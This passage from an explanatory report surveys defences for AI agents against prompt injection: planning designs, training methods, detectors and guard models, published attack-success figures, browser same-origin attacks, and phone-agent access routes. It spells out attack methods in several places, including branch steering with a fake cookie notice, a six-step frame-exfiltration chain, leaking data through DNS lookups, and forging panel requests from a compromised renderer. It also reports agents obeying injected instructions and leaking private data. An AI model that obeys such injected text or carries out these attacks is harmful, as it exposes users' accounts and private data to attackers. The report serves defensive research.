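The completion rates are averages over three 2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. About half of Baya's advantage over the browser-only agent comes from the functions, which the second agent also had. The rest suggests that planning ahead can improve an agent's performance as well as restrict its actions, at least on sites that someone has prepared. Preparing a site takes a lot of work, and automating that work would create a new security risk, because a model exploring a site to write its functions could encounter injected instructions.

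Agents that work through screenshots have no such functions, so their plans must cover what may appear on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting. The planning model writes branches for situations that may arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page, and a quarantined vision model identifies which one applies. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The design used 88 per cent more tokens than the undefended agent. A version that used Fides needed almost 30 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, because it queried the planning model again at every step.

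These branches give attackers a new target. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent's plan already included an instruction to click on cookie notices, so the agent clicked and landed on the attacker's site. In this attack, which they call branch steering, a false observation is enough to make the agent take the wrong branch, so the attacker doesn't need to inject a command.

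Zingrillo and colleagues found that branch steering succeeded in 65 of 74 cases against the adapted CaMeL. Their system, COBRA, sets limits for each branch in advance, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may submit. It checks the web requests that result from clicks, because a click's effect cannot be determined from its position. None of 199 attacks on COBRA succeeded. On a separate set of 361 computer tasks, COBRA with Sonnet 5 completed 38.8 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for an undefended agent using the same model. Both had up to five attempts per task.

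COBRA can check only what appears in the request. If a shop's checkout request lists the items but not the total, the agent has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement may show a false one. COBRA also needs a description of each site's operations to tell a permitted comment from a change to the account's access keys. In another test, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded without such descriptions, all of them on sites the agent was allowed to visit, and none succeeded with them.

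Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. If a user says "read my mail and do whatever my boss asks", the instructions are in the mail. Costa and colleagues suggest letting a quarantined model choose from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message. An attacker could trigger the wrong action but not add a new one to the list. An agent that has to carry out arbitrary requests from its mail lacks this protection, so its security depends largely on how well the model recognises instructions it should refuse.

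## Training models and filters to resist injected instructions

To help a model recognise injected instructions, developers train it to disregard instructions from the wrong source and add detectors that look for injections in what it reads or does. Both controls are probabilistic, so they make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out.

### Training a model to rank instructions

A model that has learned to be helpful tends to follow any instruction in its prompt. To change this, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then anything in a tool result. They taught the ranking with two kinds of example:

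- **Conflicting instructions:** a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher one. The target answer is what the model would have written if the lower-ranked instruction had been absent.
- **Compatible instructions:** the researchers split one request into parts and place them at different ranks. The target is an answer to the whole request, so the model doesn't learn to ignore everything below the top.

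In the invoice case, a conflicting example would contain the user's request and the email with the planted paragraph. The target output would be the payment to the plumber, and training would make the model more likely to produce it.

Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction on a web page or in a tool result as one the model should ignore. This makes training examples easy to label, but the rule covers a plumber's request to "please quote the invoice number with your payment" as well as an attacker's injected instructions. A model can learn to distinguish the two only if someone writes training examples that show the difference.

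### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ, which Sizhe Chen, Julien Piet and colleagues at Berkeley presented in 2025, resembles the interface that Willison hoped for in 2022, with separate fields for instructions and data. Ordinary software joins the two fields with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The model then has to learn to respect it. The researchers add instructions to the data field of some training examples and keep the answer to the real instruction as the target. For an instruction s, data d′ containing an injection, and the right answer y, training minimises

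```
−log P(y | s, d′)
```

which is smallest when the model gives y a high probability. The model never sees an example of what it should avoid.

SecAlign, by an overlapping group, adds that example. Each training item has an injected input x, a good answer y⁺ that follows the user, and a bad answer y⁻ that follows the attacker. Training minimises a standard loss for learning from preferences:

```
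−log σ( β · [ log P(y⁺|x)/P₀(y⁺|x) − log P(y⁻|x)/P₀(y⁻|x) ] )
```

P₀ is the model before this training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change from P₀. The loss falls when the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. For the invoice agent, y⁺ might be making the payment and y⁻ searching for the bank's mail.

The marker filter in StruQ is deterministic, but the model is not guaranteed to ignore instructions in the data. Both methods began with prompts containing one instruction and one piece of data, while an agent's prompt can contain dozens of tool results, some of which the agent must act on.

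### Training against automated attackers

A fixed set of injections soon becomes out of date, so developers also use programs that generate new ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a loop in which developers train a system against simulated attackers. An attacking model writes an injection, the agent runs with it in a simulated environment, and the software records whether the agent followed the injected instructions. Developers reward the attacking model when its injection succeeds and train the agent to complete the user's task without following the injected instructions.

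In December 2025, OpenAI described a model that attacks its browser agent with injected instructions. The attacking model tries an injection in a simulator, reads a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the text before making a final attempt. Google similarly used automated attacks on Gemini, fine-tuning it to continue with the user's request when it encountered an attack.

The loop makes a model resistant to attacks that the attacking model can find, but a better or different attacker may find others that work.

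### Detectors

An input classifier is a separate, usually small model that reads a piece of text and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. It takes little compute, but its main weakness is that it can miss injections that look like ordinary business mail. The invoice attack exploits this by presenting its request for certain messages as a payment formality, and EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier by also resembling ordinary mail.

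A probe detects injected instructions from activations, the lists of numbers that the agent's own model computes while it reads a text. A developer collects activations h from clean and injected texts and fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is high for the injected ones. The check takes little extra compute because the model computes h anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes injection probes that inspect tool results in many of its products before the model acts on them. Anthropic's "auto mode" adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

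Task Shield, a system from 2024, uses a language model to list the instructions and tool calls in the conversation and judge whether each one contributes to something the user asked for. If a call does not, the agent receives feedback and has to reconsider. A search for the bank's mail does not help to pay a plumber, so Task Shield should catch it. But the attacker tries to get past this check by presenting the search as a verification step that the payment requires. A payment to a forged account would pass, because paying is the user's task.

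MELON (2025) runs the agent twice. The second run keeps the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral task. If both runs propose similar tool calls, those calls probably came from the tool results, and MELON raises an alarm. In the invoice case, the second run should search for the bank's mail only if the planted paragraph prompts it.

This test has an advantage over a classifier because it does not depend on how suspicious the paragraph looks. However, it takes roughly twice as much computation, and it could flag an honest invoice, since an invoice requests payment and the masked run may also propose paying it. An attacker could also word the paragraph so that it applies only when the assistant is about to pay a bill. The masked run would then not act on it, and the two runs would differ.

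### WebAgentGuard

A guard model is a separate model that watches the agent. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgentGuard*, trained one for web agents. At each step, the guard receives the user's request, a screenshot and the page's text. It decides whether the page contains an injection while the agent is still choosing its action. The rule is

```
execute the action   if g = 1, or if g = 0 and h = 1
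end the task         otherwise
```

where g = 1 means that the guard found no injection and h = 1 means that the user approved the action anyway. The guard judges the page and not the action, so it raises an alarm even when the agent has ignored the injected text.

GPT-5 wrote the training pages, covering 164 topics in 230 design styles, and the researchers inserted unrelated instructions at random places in some of them. They first trained the guard to imitate GPT-5's written reasoning about each page. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the guard's output had the required format and the right verdict, and 0 otherwise.

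The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, caught 98.4 per cent of the injections on 500 new pages of the same kind and flagged none of 500 clean ones. The model it was built from caught 6.4 per cent. On fake pop-ups added to popular real websites, the larger version caught 90.2 per cent, but the published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 8 per cent of clean pages. False alarms may therefore be much more common on real sites than on synthetic ones.

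Older detectors did worse. On the synthetic pages, Meta's Prompt-Guard-1 caught 93.4 per cent of the injections, but its precision implies that it also flagged 81 per cent of the clean pages. Its successor, Prompt-Guard-2, caught 2.6 per cent of the injections.

Chen and colleagues also attached the guard to two agents that used 2025 models. Without it, attacks succeeded in 84 to 97 per cent of runs against the weaker agent, and the larger guard reduced this to zero on all three test sites. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions made little difference, and attacks sometimes succeeded more often with it. The guard took 3.2 seconds per step and the agents took at least 5.4, so running the guard in parallel with the agents added no delay. The agents completed somewhat fewer harmless tasks, especially on shopping sites, but letting the user confirm once that an alarm was false recovered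 part of this loss.

An attacker can also put instructions for the guard in the page. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that told the guard to report the page as clean. Detection improved in most cases because the added sentence was a conspicuous injection. But on one benchmark, placing it at the end of the page lowered the larger guard's detection rate from 93.7 to 90.2 per cent. They tested only this sentence, so an attacker who kept revising it might do better. In the failures they examined, the guard identified the injected instruction early in its reasoning but did not account for it later and approved the page.

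### Published injection results

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures. The results below are for Fable 5.1, from September 2026. Gray Swan, a security firm, compiled the benchmark in the first row from attacks that people submitted to public competitions. The firm also built Shade, an attack program that combines search, reinforcement learning and human advice.

| Test | Attempts | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
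|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | Not tested |
| The same benchmark | 15 | 1.0% | Not tested |
| Coding, original Shade attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker, same 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
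| Operating a computer's screen, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% |

The safeguards are the injection probes and, for browsing, the full auto mode. For the benchmark, the percentage is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. In the other tests, a scenario counts if any attempt succeeded.

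The stronger coding attacker differs from the original mainly in its training, which was longer and used more varied attacks. Against Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, it raised the success rate without probes from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent. The first figure alone would have made the model look fairly safe. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios and a real attacker rarely gets 200 tries at an unfamiliar system. That is a fair reason not to treat 90.93 per cent as a forecast, but it also applies to the 2.68 per cent figure.

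Many of the failures counted against Fable 5.1 came from an older model. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests, and these can divert a request to an older model. In the original coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95 per cent of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. Every successful attack was on one of those requests, and none succeeded on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In that test, the classifiers had thus made the product more vulnerable to injected instructions. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, the two models did about equally well.

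The zero for browsing is based on 1,100 attempts. Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test does not measure how well auto mode would resist an attacker who kept adapting to it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it covers. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting injected instructions and refusing users' harmful requests are separate abilities. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the card for Fable 5.1's successor, which appeared in November.

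The Fable 5.1 card gives Gray Swan benchmark results for other developers' models. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among them, with a 9.2 per cent chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI advised in March 2026 designing systems so that a successful manipulation can do only limited harm.

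These figures do not support a ranking of developers, for several reasons:

- **Safeguards differ.** Gray Swan tested Claude without injection-specific safeguards. It tested other models through their public interfaces, which may or may not include extra protection.
- **Some models were targets.** Competitors tailored their attacks to the models in the competitions, which therefore do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic left those models out of its comparison for this reason, but the remaining ones may still resemble the targets to different degrees.
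- **Coverage differs.** Gray Swan did not run Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, on the screen-operation scenarios, where Fable 5.1 had most of its failures.
- **Tests change.** The Decoder gives Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0 per cent at its release. In the September card it is 4.8 per cent, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.
- **The number of attempts matters.** For Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8 per cent for one attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th.

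Even among Anthropic's models, the ranking depends on the test. Claude Sonnet 5 was far more resistant than Fable 5.1 to the original coding attacker, but less resistant when the models operated a screen.

The figures also show why multiplying failure rates is misleading. If each of 200 attempts had an independent 2.05 per cent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in about 98 per cent of scenarios. The actual share was 45 per cent, so some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. Layers of defence are not independent either. Against the stronger coding attacker, probes cut the attack success rate by four fifths for Opus 5, but only from 19.47 to 15.76 per cent for Sonnet 5. The probes apparently missed many of the attacks that succeeded against Sonnet 5.

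### False alarms

A detector's accuracy can sound much better than it is in use, because hostile pages are rare. Suppose that 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, which is an assumption and not a measured rate. A detector catches 99 per cent of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. Over a million pages, the result is:

| | Pages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 99 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |

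There are about 100 false alarms for each hostile page flagged. An agent that reads 200 pages a day would interrupt its user with a false alarm twice a day and meet a hostile page about once every 50 days, by which time the user has probably learned to click "continue".

On real websites, WebAgentGuard detected about 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of clean pages. At those rates, false alarms would outnumber real ones by nearly 900 to 1. For one false alarm per real one, a detector could flag only about 1 clean page in 10,000, and few published tests are large enough to establish a rate that low. WebAgentGuard raised no false alarms on 500 synthetic pages, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, which would still mean some 60 false alarms for each real one.

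Developers can make false alarms less disruptive more easily than they can make them rarer. The harness could remove the suspicious passage and let the agent continue, though this might delete the amount due from an honest invoice. It could instead record the flag and ask the user only if the agent later tries to make a payment or send an email. An agent that reads 200 pages and makes one payment would then interrupt its user at most once.

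### What these defences are good for

Training and detectors preserve much of an agent's usefulness. The agent in the Fides test completed barely half of its banking tasks, whereas a well-trained model can read the same files and still do the tasks.

They also cover harms that no rule describes. For example, the invoice policy does not check what the agent writes to its user, but a detector might flag a phishing link there.

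A security boundary has to stop people who are trying to cross it, but models and filters trained to resist injected instructions have only been shown to stop a share of the attacks in particular tests. Researchers have broken many published defences by adapting their attacks to them. Even a low failure rate matters because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

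The invoice agent therefore still needs its saved payee and spending limit, no matter how good the model's published results are. Better training could justify giving the agent wider permissions where mistakes are easy to undo, such as labeling and sorting mail from strangers.

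## Agents in web browsers

A browser agent can pay the plumber without special mail or payment tools. It opens the user's webmail and bank in a browser, then clicks and types as the user would. This works on almost any site, but it gives the harness less information to check, because "click element 14" could mean opening a message or sending one. The browser is also logged in to the user's other accounts. Browsers protect those logins from hostile pages with a rule that was not designed for agents.

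### The same-origin policy

Suppose a user has a bank's page open in one tab and a hostile page in another. The hostile page contains a script, a small program that the browser runs automatically. The same-origin policy stops this script from reading or changing the bank's page. Browsers have had the policy since 1995. A page's origin has three parts, all taken from its address:

```
origin = (scheme, host name, port)
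```

The scheme is usually http or its encrypted version, https. Two pages on the bank's site have the same origin only if all three parts match, so the http and https versions of one page have different origins. The policy still applies if the hostile page displays the bank's page inside a frame, an area of one page that shows another. The user sees both pages, but the hostile page's script cannot read the bank's page.

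The same-origin policy does not stop a user, or a browser agent acting for the user, from copying an account number from one tab to another. The agent can read the bank's page with the user's login, keep the text in its prompt and type it into the next site. If that site is hostile and the agent follows an instruction injected there, the attacker gets data that the policy would have kept from the site's scripts. The user's protection then depends on the agent's ability to resist injection.

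### The University of Washington tests

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how seven browsers with built-in or added agents handle this border. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026. The outer test page said that a fictional Alice likes cats, and a frame from another site mentioned horses. If an agent included horses in its answer, it had read the frame.

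| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads hidden passwords | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | After switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, in logged-in mode | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
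| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

Four of the products can both read a frame from another site and type into a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how an attacker could use this combination:

1. The user visits the attacker's page.
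2. The page loads a sensitive page from another site in a frame.
3. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
4. The agent reads both pages and follows an injected instruction to include the framed content in its summary.
5. The agent types the summary into a form on the attacker's page.
6. The form submits itself, which sends the content to the attacker.

This version works only if the sensitive site lets other sites load it in a frame and its cookies, the stored data that identify a logged-in user, also work inside that frame. Many sites with private data block one or the other. The attack can also work in reverse, when a malicious advertisement in a frame steals from the page around it. The two conditions do not apply in this case because the user has already opened that page and logged in. For example, an advertisement next to the user's webmail could take the text of the open message.

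Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the attack in both directions against ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, using their own test pages and a simplified injection. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the attack, but they found no working injection for these three. When told to do whatever a test page instructed, all three refused, while Atlas complied. The study is therefore good evidence of what the agents can reach, but it does not show how often a real attack would succeed.

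Claude for Chrome is a browser extension with access to every site, so it could also run its own scripts inside any page or frame. A successful injection could therefore change the page as well as read it. In the researchers' demonstration, the user still had to confirm the action.

Attackers can also mislead some agents without prompt injection. Several agents combined facts from different sites in their chat history, so if a user once visited a fake bank page, the agent might later give that page's phone number as the bank's. A user who phones a plumber to confirm an account number should therefore not get the phone number from the agent's memory.

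### How vendors responded

The researchers gave all the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with them. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack. Perplexity also declined, according to a later press release from the University of Washington, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. The paper recommends avoiding agentic browsers for now. In their public FAQ, updated on 15 April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution and single out Claude for Chrome as especially powerful.

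The release notes up to 10 March in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026) list no change to what the agent can read across sites. In later tests, published in June, testers still got Atlas and Comet to carry private data from one site to another.

### SOPBench

Those tests are part of SOPBench, a benchmark that *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces to measure such leaks. In each run, the agent first does a harmless task on a page with private data, such as a mailbox or bank account. It then does another harmless task on a different site, where the attacker has planted an instruction to write down the data from the first page. Nearly all the pages are synthetic. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker asked for, so partial leaks do not count.

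Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each pair of sites had only three runs, so the totals are more reliable than the figures for any one pair. Against Atlas, attacks through Google Forms succeeded in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 12 of 30 through GitHub. The attacker controls the whole form, and the user has asked the agent to fill in text boxes. Developers have since replaced these models, and Anthropic's injection figures for browsing suggest that newer ones may resist better.

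Wang and colleagues also found leaks without an attacker. They embedded a private page in a frame on another site and asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box. BrowserOS copied private data from the frame into the text box in every run. However, the request came close to asking for this, and outside the test, the private site would have to allow other sites to frame it. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other without an injection, it leaked nothing.

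SOPGuard, a system added to BrowserOS to stop the leaks, labels everything the agent reads with its origin, much as Fides labels data with its permitted readers. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin and, if they differ, asks the user whether to proceed. This reduced violations on the benchmark to zero. Tasks took 2 to 6 per cent longer, and completion rates did not change measurably.

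The difficult part is labelling text that the agent has rewritten. If that text inherited every label in the prompt, as it does by default in Fides, almost every browser task involving two sites would trigger a warning. SOPGuard instead prompts the agent's own model to list the sources it used. This makes the labels probabilistic, and an attacker can try to influence the model's output. Attacks designed to influence it raised the violation rate only slightly in a sample of 100 cases, but Wang and colleagues think stronger attacks may exist. The user can also approve a leak by mistake.

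### Four trust zones

Typing into a page is only one way for data to leave a browser. The security firm behind Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides an agentic browser into four trust zones:

- the chat context, where the agent keeps the conversation and its working data;
- third-party servers, mainly those that run the model;
- browsing origins, with each website as a separate zone;
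- the external network, including the attacker's sites and files.

The firm then groups unwanted movements between the zones into four classes. The invoice task could involve all of them:

| Class | Movement of data | Example in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network to chat context | The agent reads the planted paragraph |
| CTX_IN | Browsing origin to chat context | The agent reads the bank's messages |
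| CTX_OUT | Chat context to external network | The agent opens a link that contains those messages |
| REV_CTX_IN | Chat context to browsing origin | The agent follows a login link and signs the user in to the attacker's account |

Data theft usually combines the first three classes, which correspond closely to Willison's lethal trifecta. The fourth covers attacks outside the trifecta. In one of Trail of Bits' demonstrations, a user asked the agent to summarize a page, and the agent opened a login link hidden in it. This logged the user into the attacker's account without their knowledge, and they might have entered private information there.

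Another demonstration got around a list of approved sites. The agent tried to open a non-existent address under wikipedia.org that began with the stolen word. The browser looked up the address on the network, so anyone monitoring unencrypted lookups could read the word. A rule that checks only whether an address ends in an approved domain would allow this. Trail of Bits did not name the products it attacked because their vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

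### When a page takes over its browser process

Browsers have a second line of defence, called site isolation. Chrome runs each site's pages in a separate process, known as a renderer. An attacker who exploits a bug to take over one renderer still needs a second bug to escape from it and read other sites.

Lee, Keum and colleagues showed in *Site Isolation is Dead*, presented at a 2026 security conference, that an agent can make the second bug unnecessary. They studied two open-source browsers and seven Chrome extensions. In these products, the user types a request into a panel, which sends it to a trusted background process that runs the agent. The researchers took over a renderer and used it to send the background process a forged request that appeared to come from the panel. The agent then carried out the request on other sites.

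Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages does not help here, because the forged message reaches the model as the user's request. In one demonstration, the agent opened a conference submission site, downloaded the user's unpublished paper and sent a summary of its abstract to the attacker. A second attack read the agent's stored data, such as chat histories and the keys for paid access to a model.

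All nine products were vulnerable to the second attack and eight to the first. The exception, WebPilot, could only read and summarise pages, so a forged request could do little. The attacks require an exploitable browser bug. Lee and colleagues used two known bugs in an old version of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. Fully updated browsers are harder to attack, but Trail of Bits reports that many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on Chromium's security fixes.

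The main repair is a simple check that each request to the background process comes from its own panel. This works because the browser attaches the sender's true origin to each message, and a compromised renderer cannot change it. The background process should also keep stored secrets where renderers cannot read them. After Lee and colleagues reported the flaw, BrowserOS moved its agent to a small server on the user's computer. This weakened security further, because an ordinary web page could now send the server a forged request without exploiting any browser bug.

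### Limiting the sites in a task

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The harness would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat:

- With no origins on the list, the agent may make any request.
- With one origin, it may make requests only to that origin.
- With two or more, it may make no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

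This rule would stop most of the attacks above without detecting injections, but it would also block the invoice task, because the agent could not open the bank's site after reading the mail. A developer could run the two steps in separate sessions and have the harness pass only the amount from the first to the second, as the two-model designs do.

Google's plan for Chrome is more permissive. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of sites for each task. The agent can read sites in the first set, and can also click and type on those in the second. A gating function that does not receive web content decides whether a site is relevant to the task. Chrome withholds from the model any frame that comes from a site outside both sets, such as one containing an unrelated advertisement. A deterministic check also restricts the web addresses the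 model writes to known, public ones.

Google's first implementation of the design in Chrome tracked only the sites where the agent can both read and act. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Gemini reading frames from other sites a few weeks after Google published the design.

For the invoice, the agent would ideally have read access to webmail and both read and write access to the bank. But searching the mailbox involves typing and clicking, so the agent may need write access to webmail too, and a site-wide permission that allows searching also allows sending. Trail of Bits exploited this weakness on Instagram, where a malicious direct message got an agent to collect the user's contact names or snippets of other messages. The agent could then send them out through Instagram's own chat.

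### Logged-out browsing and restricted page access

An attacker can steal much less through an agent that doesn't have the user's logins. Atlas offers a logged-out mode in which the agent does not use existing cookies and can access an account only with the user's specific approval. Trail of Bits similarly recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, history or stored data. This suits tasks that need no login, such as comparing plumbers' prices. But for the invoice task, the user has to log in to the mailbox and the bank again, after which the agent can carry data between the two sites as before.

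Firefox AI Mode restricts the model's access to pages. When the user clicks "Summarize page", Firefox sends the model the text of the outer page and leaves out all frames. The model cannot open another page or type anything. An injected instruction can still distort the summary, but it cannot make the model act on a site. The user therefore has to carry out tasks such as paying a plumber without the model's help.

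### A separate model that vets actions

In Chrome, a second model called the User Alignment Critic checks each action that the main model proposes. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page cannot give it instructions directly. If the action does not serve the user's goal, the critic rejects it and the main model has to replan. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

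The critic should reject a search for the bank's messages during the invoice task. Like Task Shield, it would probably accept a payment to a forged account, because it cannot see where the account number came from. Chrome therefore also asks the user before the agent opens a banking site or uses a saved password, and tries to ask before a purchase. The question has to appear outside the web page, because an agent that can click on the page can also click through a consent screen there.

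Google has not published success rates for the design, but Lee and colleagues tested a similar guardrail on 100 web tasks. They stopped web content from reaching the part of the agent that makes the plan, and had a separate model compare each action with the plan and the user's request. In BrowserOS, the attack success rate fell from 89 per cent to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 20 per cent to 14. Keeping web content out of the plan stopped 85 of the 100 attacks, and the checking model stopped the other 15. In Nanobrowser, one of the extensions, the attack success rate fell from 52 per cent to zero with no loss of completed tasks. Every attack tried only to make the agent open one address, so the results are little evidence of how well the guardrail stops subtler attacks, such as changing the details of a permitted action.

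### Confinement within a page

Limits on whole sites do not help when the attacker's text and the dangerous button are on the same site. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan et al., 2026) describes a system of the same name that sets permissions for individual parts of a page.

A web page is a tree of elements, in which a section may contain reviews and a review may contain a "reply" button. For each button, link or text box, Prismata gives a model the user's task and only the elements on the path from the top of the tree to that item. The model then decides whether the task needs the item. A hostile review elsewhere on the page cannot affect this decision because the review is not in the model's input.

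Sometimes the attacker's text is on the path itself. A second check therefore works down from the top and labels each element before looking inside it. When it reaches a heading such as "Customer reviews", it marks everything below as written by users. Prismata then hides that content, or makes it read-only if the task requires it. Ordinary code enforces the stricter result for each element e:

```
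permission(e) = min(action_gate(e), content_label(e))
```

On a webmail page, the agent could read the invoice while Prismata disabled the forwarding settings. The models can still mislabel an element, but an attacker can influence only the labels of elements whose path includes the attacker's text. Villa and Tan examined 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on real pages, using language models for the labelling. Only 1.2 per cent had a clickable or fillable element beneath them, and 0.1 per cent also lacked an earlier heading or other warning cue for the second check.

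In tests with three kinds of malicious pop-up, Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 per cent. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 26.6 per cent of tasks with Prismata and 29.9 per cent without it. On a set of 20 tasks, model costs rose by 47 per cent even with caching. The total duration of model requests rose about two and a half times, although some requests can run in parallel.

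Prismata does not protect agents that work from screenshots, and it cannot stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as a fake review or a forged invoice. Villa and Tan also ran an established set of attacks called WASP, but only one of them succeeded even without Prismata, so the test provides little evidence of how well Prismata works.

### Requirements for a browser agent

These attacks suggest requirements that a tester can check with a few web pages, a test mailbox and a server that records what it receives:

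| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The model receives frames only from sites that the task needs | Put a unique word in an unrelated frame and check that it does not enter the prompt |
| Private data moves between sites only under a fixed rule or with the user's approval | Put a unique code in the mailbox, send the agent to a hostile form and check what the form's server receives |
| Web addresses do not carry private data out | Look for the same code in requested addresses and name lookups, including in encoded form |
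| The agent uses only the logins that the task needs | Have it open an unrelated site that greets logged-in users by name |
| The agent cannot switch the user to another account | Hide a login link in a page and check which account is active afterwards |
| Passwords do not reach the model | Type a known word into a password field and search the prompt for it |
| On a permitted site, the agent can use only the functions that the task needs | During an invoice task, have it try to change the mail-forwarding settings |
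| Only the user's panel can start a task | Send forged requests from an ordinary web page and from a compromised renderer |
| Remembered facts keep their source | Show the agent a false phone number on one site and ask for the number later |
| The browser has current security fixes | Compare its Chromium version with the latest release |

An agent can pass a security test because the browser blocked the forbidden action or because the model did not attempt it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner often could not tell which, because they tested finished products from outside. A developer can find out by replacing the model with a short script that always attempts the action. If the browser blocks it, the protection does not depend on how the agent's model behaves. Where another model makes the decision, as in Chrome's critic or Prismata's labelling, the tester also has to attack that model.

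## Agents on phones

On a phone, a plumber's invoice and the user's bank are usually in different apps, and the operating system separates apps more strictly than a browser separates tabs. An agent has to get past this separation to pay the invoice, and the method it uses largely determines what an attacker can reach through the agent.

### How phones separate apps, and how agents get past it

Android runs each app under its own system account, with private storage that other apps cannot open. An app normally cannot see another app's screen or press its buttons. It must ask to use the user's contacts, location or microphone, and the user can refuse or change the decision later. An app can also mark a screen as secure, which keeps it out of ordinary screenshots. Apple confines iPhone apps in much the same way. No ordinary permission lets an app press the buttons in another company's banking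 app, because until recently only people needed to do that.

Accessibility services are an exception, made for people who cannot easily see or touch the screen. A screen reader needs the text and position of every button and has to press one when the user asks. An agent can register as an accessibility service. Once the user turns it on in the settings, it can read the element tree, a structured list of what is on the screen, and can tap, scroll and type in other apps.

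A malicious app can register in the same way. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, used an accessibility service to record what five agents typed, and the service captured the test name in every trial. They report that it can also read password fields, although their test used a calendar entry.

Developers control test phones from a computer through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), over a cable or Wi-Fi. ADB commands can take screenshots, launch apps and imitate taps. Many research agents use ADB, with the harness running on the computer. The user has to switch on debugging, a setting meant for developers, and leave it on while the agent works.

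Phone makers can also build an assistant into the operating system and give it permissions that no downloaded app can get. Finally, an app can offer functions to agents, such as "search mail" or "make a payment". The agent calls a function with arguments, like any other tool, and never sees the app's screen.

| Route | What the agent can see | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility service | Text and layout of almost any open app | Tap, scroll and type in that app | The user turns the whole service on or off |
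| Debugging connection | Screenshots and the element tree | Tap, type, launch apps and run system commands | The user turns debugging on or off and approves the computer |
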